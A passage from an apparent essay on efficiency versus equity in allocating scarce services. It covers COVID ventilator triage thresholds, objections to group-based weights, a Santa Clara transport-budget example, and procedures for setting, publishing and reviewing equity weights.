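The conflict between efficiency and equity is sharpest when ventilators are scarce and efficiency is measured in lives saved. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* (Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann, 2024) reviews the positions ethicists took during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some hold that triage should save the most lives and leave social injustice to other policies, because everyone would agree to such a rule before knowing who will fall ill. But people in deprived groups already know they are more likely to have the illnesses that lower their priority.

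One compromise gives weight to fairness only where this would lose few lives. The bioethicist Lynette Reid accepts that a patient with a 90% chance of survival should come before one with a 10% chance, but argues that small differences do not justify treating people differently. Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients and one ventilator per pair. If the chances in each pair are 60% and 50%, always choosing the patient with the better chance saves 60 people on average, and tossing a coin saves 55. If the chances are 90% and 10%, tossing a coin reduces the number saved from 90 to 50. Tossing a coin only when the chances are close therefore limits the loss, but five more deaths are not negligible, and a patient whose chance is slightly too low to qualify for the coin toss gains nothing.

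Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi, whom Holzer and colleagues discuss, argue that reducing injustice does not justify even one extra death, as when a policy leads to 1,001 deaths instead of 1,000. Holzer and colleagues answer that injustice does harm too, including shorter lives and lost trust, and that these harms accumulate. They argue that it is implausible that one more death outweighs these harms in every society, however deep the injustice.

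Holzer and colleagues base their own threshold on the severity of the injustice, not the chance of survival. They argue that saving the most lives should come first in an acute emergency, or in a society that is only moderately unjust. Social justice can take priority where disparities are severe, or when a crisis has become lasting and triage decisions shape people's health for years. This explains why two countries could reasonably adopt different rules. But Holzer and colleagues concede that their proposal doesn't specify where a hospital should set the threshold. A government could also declare its own society "moderately unjust" whenever that was convenient. The proposal is most useful as a demand that triage guidelines state openly what they give up and why.

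### Objections to weights for particular groups

Many people who want to help the worst off still object to weighting people by race, language or sex. Koenecke and colleagues presented their respondents with a version of this objection, that it is wrong to prefer people because of the language they speak and fairest to help as many as possible. The usual reply is that a rule which ignores language already favours English speakers, because they are cheaper to reach. Both sides can claim to oppose preferential treatment because they disagree about which starting point is neutral.

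Group weights are also imprecise. A weight on deprived areas favours their well-off residents too, and does nothing for poor people elsewhere. Asamani and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to districts with bad health results may give managers a reason to keep the results bad.

The law may rule out some weights. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that optimising for parity across protected groups is unlawful in some contexts in the United States. Their example comes from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. With a budget of $80,000 for rides to court, the office would get the most court appearances per dollar by spending an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, largely because Vietnamese clients tend to live further away. The office could try to narrow the gap without referring to ethnicity, by balancing spending between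 near and distant neighbourhoods. Whether that is lawful depends on the jurisdiction and perhaps on the purpose, so the office needs legal advice before it designs the rule.

Weights based on health avoid some of these problems. Cookson and colleagues point out that many weighting systems are based on people's current illness or expected lifetime health, not their social group. An aversion parameter such as ε works in a similar way. The deprived group in the screening case gets extra weight only because its members have less health, and it would lose that weight if they caught up. But such a rule leaves out any unfairness that doesn't show up in the health data.

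### Setting the weight in a public service

The body accountable for the service should set the weight. Cookson and colleagues hold that decision-makers, not analysts, should decide this in consultation with the people affected. Analysts should prepare three or four policies from the frontier, check that each is lawful, and find the weights at which the best choice changes. If every plausible weight leads to the same policy, as at $30 million in Ethiopia, the body can stop there. Otherwise it should consult, and include people whom a general survey would miss, such as those who don't speak the majority language or have dropped out of the service.

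The body should decide what it will guarantee to everyone before it discusses weights. Where some people respond poorly to help, promising everyone a minimum chance of receiving it is safer than promising an outcome.

The service should then publish the rule and its estimated effects in units that people recognise. Take the phone programme with 100 patients like A, 100 like B and ten calls a week, under the simple policy that gives each patient a fixed chance of a call. The notice could read as follows:

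> Every patient has at least a 2% chance of a call each week. With this guarantee, about 65 of the 100 B patients will receive at least one call in a year, whereas none would without it. We expect the guarantee to reduce listening by about 15 weeks a year across all 200 patients, or 3% of what the calls achieve.

The notice should also name the policies the body rejected and explain why. A patient who disagrees can then challenge the judgement, and a later committee can check whether the estimate was right.

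Lotteries are suitable when the good is indivisible and the candidates would benefit about equally, or when the evidence is too weak to rank them. Compared with choosing the person who would benefit more, a fair draw between two people has an expected loss of half the difference in their benefit, so the service can set in advance the largest difference it will leave to chance. In a weekly programme, it should also record who has lost and give them priority after a certain number of draws. With a single ventilator, no later draw can compensate the person who loses, which is a reason to set a low limit.

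Finally, the body should set a date for reviewing the choice and list the events that would bring the review forward. These should include a change in the budget, which can determine whether the weight matters at all, the end of an emergency, and success in narrowing the gap between groups. Suppose the screening service adopts an ε of 3, which gives the deprived group a weight of about 1.7, just enough to favour targeted reminders. If that group's healthy life expectancy later rises from 60 to 66 years while the other group's stays at 72, the same ε implies a weight of only 1.3, and the service should switch to universal reminders. Between reviews the weight should stay fixed, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing who would come first.
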